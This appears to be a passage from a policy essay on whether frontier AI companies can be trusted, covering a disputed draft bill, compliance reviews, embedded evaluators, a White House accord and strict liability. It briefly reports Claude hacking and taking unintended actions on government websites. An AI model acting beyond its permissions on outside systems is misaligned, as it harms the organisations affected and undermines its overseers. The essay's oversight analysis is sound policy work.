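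Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. He conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the damage thresholds came from Californian law, though it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the courts' role in blocking models as a guard against abuse and compared it to their role in urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that this comparison weakened his case. Under the workplace safety law, a court can order a halt at once, without notice to the employer, and hear the argument afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would have required the court to hear the argument before ordering a halt.

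Several of these objections apply no matter who wrote the bill. A reader who had never heard of Anthropic could see that the instructions to the court were lopsided. Trust mattered for the ambiguous parts. If a trusted company had called the passage on state laws a drafting mistake, readers might have accepted that. Hashim saw the company's business interests winning over its safety concerns, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a lab long seen as promoting safety that was now on the defensive. That reputation may even have made the backlash worse, because people who expected more from Anthropic could feel betrayed.

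Anthropic had its own reason to distrust the government, which had tried to blacklist it in February. A company in that position would naturally want a judge between itself and any official who could switch off its product. Hashim accepted this as an explanation but not as an excuse. So a law written with industry advice also needs the companies to believe that the government won't abuse its new powers, and that belief has little to do with public opinion of the companies.

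Product launches had almost nothing to do with the quarrel. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine grievances that Calvin raised against the company, none of them about a consumer launch. Four concern its growth and research: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, the share of AI development that Claude now leads, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Two concern its documents: the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models. The others are a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill.

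Products came up only in Dario Amodei's reply to Calvin, which listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its strict filters on biological questions and its decision to delay Mythos. Amodei called the first four grievances ordinary business, defended the changes to the documents as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. Calvin and Amodei were both judging the company by what it had given up, which people who follow AI policy professionally can learn without using a chatbot.

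The distrust also didn't stop the two organisations from working together. Encode and Anthropic had supported the same AI safety bill in Massachusetts, which OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In the federal case, critics read the draft closely because they were suspicious, and this forced Anthropic to promise changes. Amodei defended stricter state laws in his November essay, although nobody has shown that the critics persuaded him.

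### Arrangements that need less trust

If rules are hard to agree on because nobody can check what the companies do, letting someone check may be easier than making the companies more trusted. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer regularly assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. They expect employees who know a review is coming to take more care, and reviewers to notice breaches the company has missed.

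How much the public learns from a review depends on how thorough it is. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a Big Four accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't hold any release until it is finished. The public would learn almost nothing from such a review. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts come every year, interview staff, inspect the company's systems and compare them with a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

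Reviews carry risks as well as fees. A reviewer may leak secrets, including the model weights that security rules are meant to protect. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone at Amazon Web Services discovered a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. A careless review could also give people false reassurance.

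A compliance review is also limited because it takes the framework as given. It can show that the company follows its rules, but not that the rules are strict enough. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer could have found out how widely OpenAI was using the model internally, which outsiders could not see, but would still have had to decide what an ambiguous row in a table meant.

Rivals might gain more from reviews than the public would. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta both define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors release. Each company therefore has a use for reliable evidence that a competitor's safeguards are real. In the two-company example, such evidence would raise *p*, while early warning that a rival is racing lowers the threshold *p* has to reach.

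Embedded evaluators go further because they stay inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each have an agreed scope. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could hold back a report until after the model it covers has been released.

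Karpf's objection that a company can remove its evaluators applies to both arrangements. Removing them would be conspicuous, though, so people would notice if these promises were broken, which is not true of most of the safety frameworks. METR has also shown some independence. Mowshowitz reported in October that it had questioned the methods behind Anthropic's Risk Report while agreeing with the conclusion that the risk was low. People have more reason to believe reassurance from an evaluator who also finds fault. To support a pact between companies, evaluators would need permission to tell rivals whether a company had started a large training run, which is more sensitive than a safety report.

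The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does much less to replace trust. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

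The accord names some of the right institutions, but it gives nobody the power to require them. People who doubt the companies' earlier promises have no new reason to believe this one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence, and that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. Navigator's October survey showed that most Americans had heard little or nothing about the event.

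Purely voluntary self-policing lasted less than two weeks. After Anthropic disclosed Claude's unintended actions on government websites on October 9, the White House ordered the frontier companies to report all known incidents of this kind immediately and to help the organisations affected. Kahn called this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of them. The pressure to go beyond voluntary rules came from a government whose own websites were involved, not from the public.

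Strict liability would work even if nobody trusted the companies. It makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, even without negligence or bad intent. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions they took. Likewise, nobody would need to find out whether OpenAI had followed its framework. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can decide how.

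The incentive weakens where safety frameworks matter most, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it sold its shares, has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its expected loss is $1.5 billion. A precaution that cost $5 billion and removed the risk would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for the company. According to Kahn, strict liability might also discourage developers from publishing open models, whose later use they can't control, and push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

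In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would shield frontier developers from lawsuits if their AI killed or badly hurt at least 100 people or did over $1 billion of property damage, even if it had helped someone use a nuclear or biological weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, according to Fortune (2026). A company's position on such a bill is better evidence about its promises on catastrophic risk than a video app is, because the bill determines who pays if those promises fail. But it is only a position, and a company gives up little by opposing a liability shield unless the shield would otherwise have passed.
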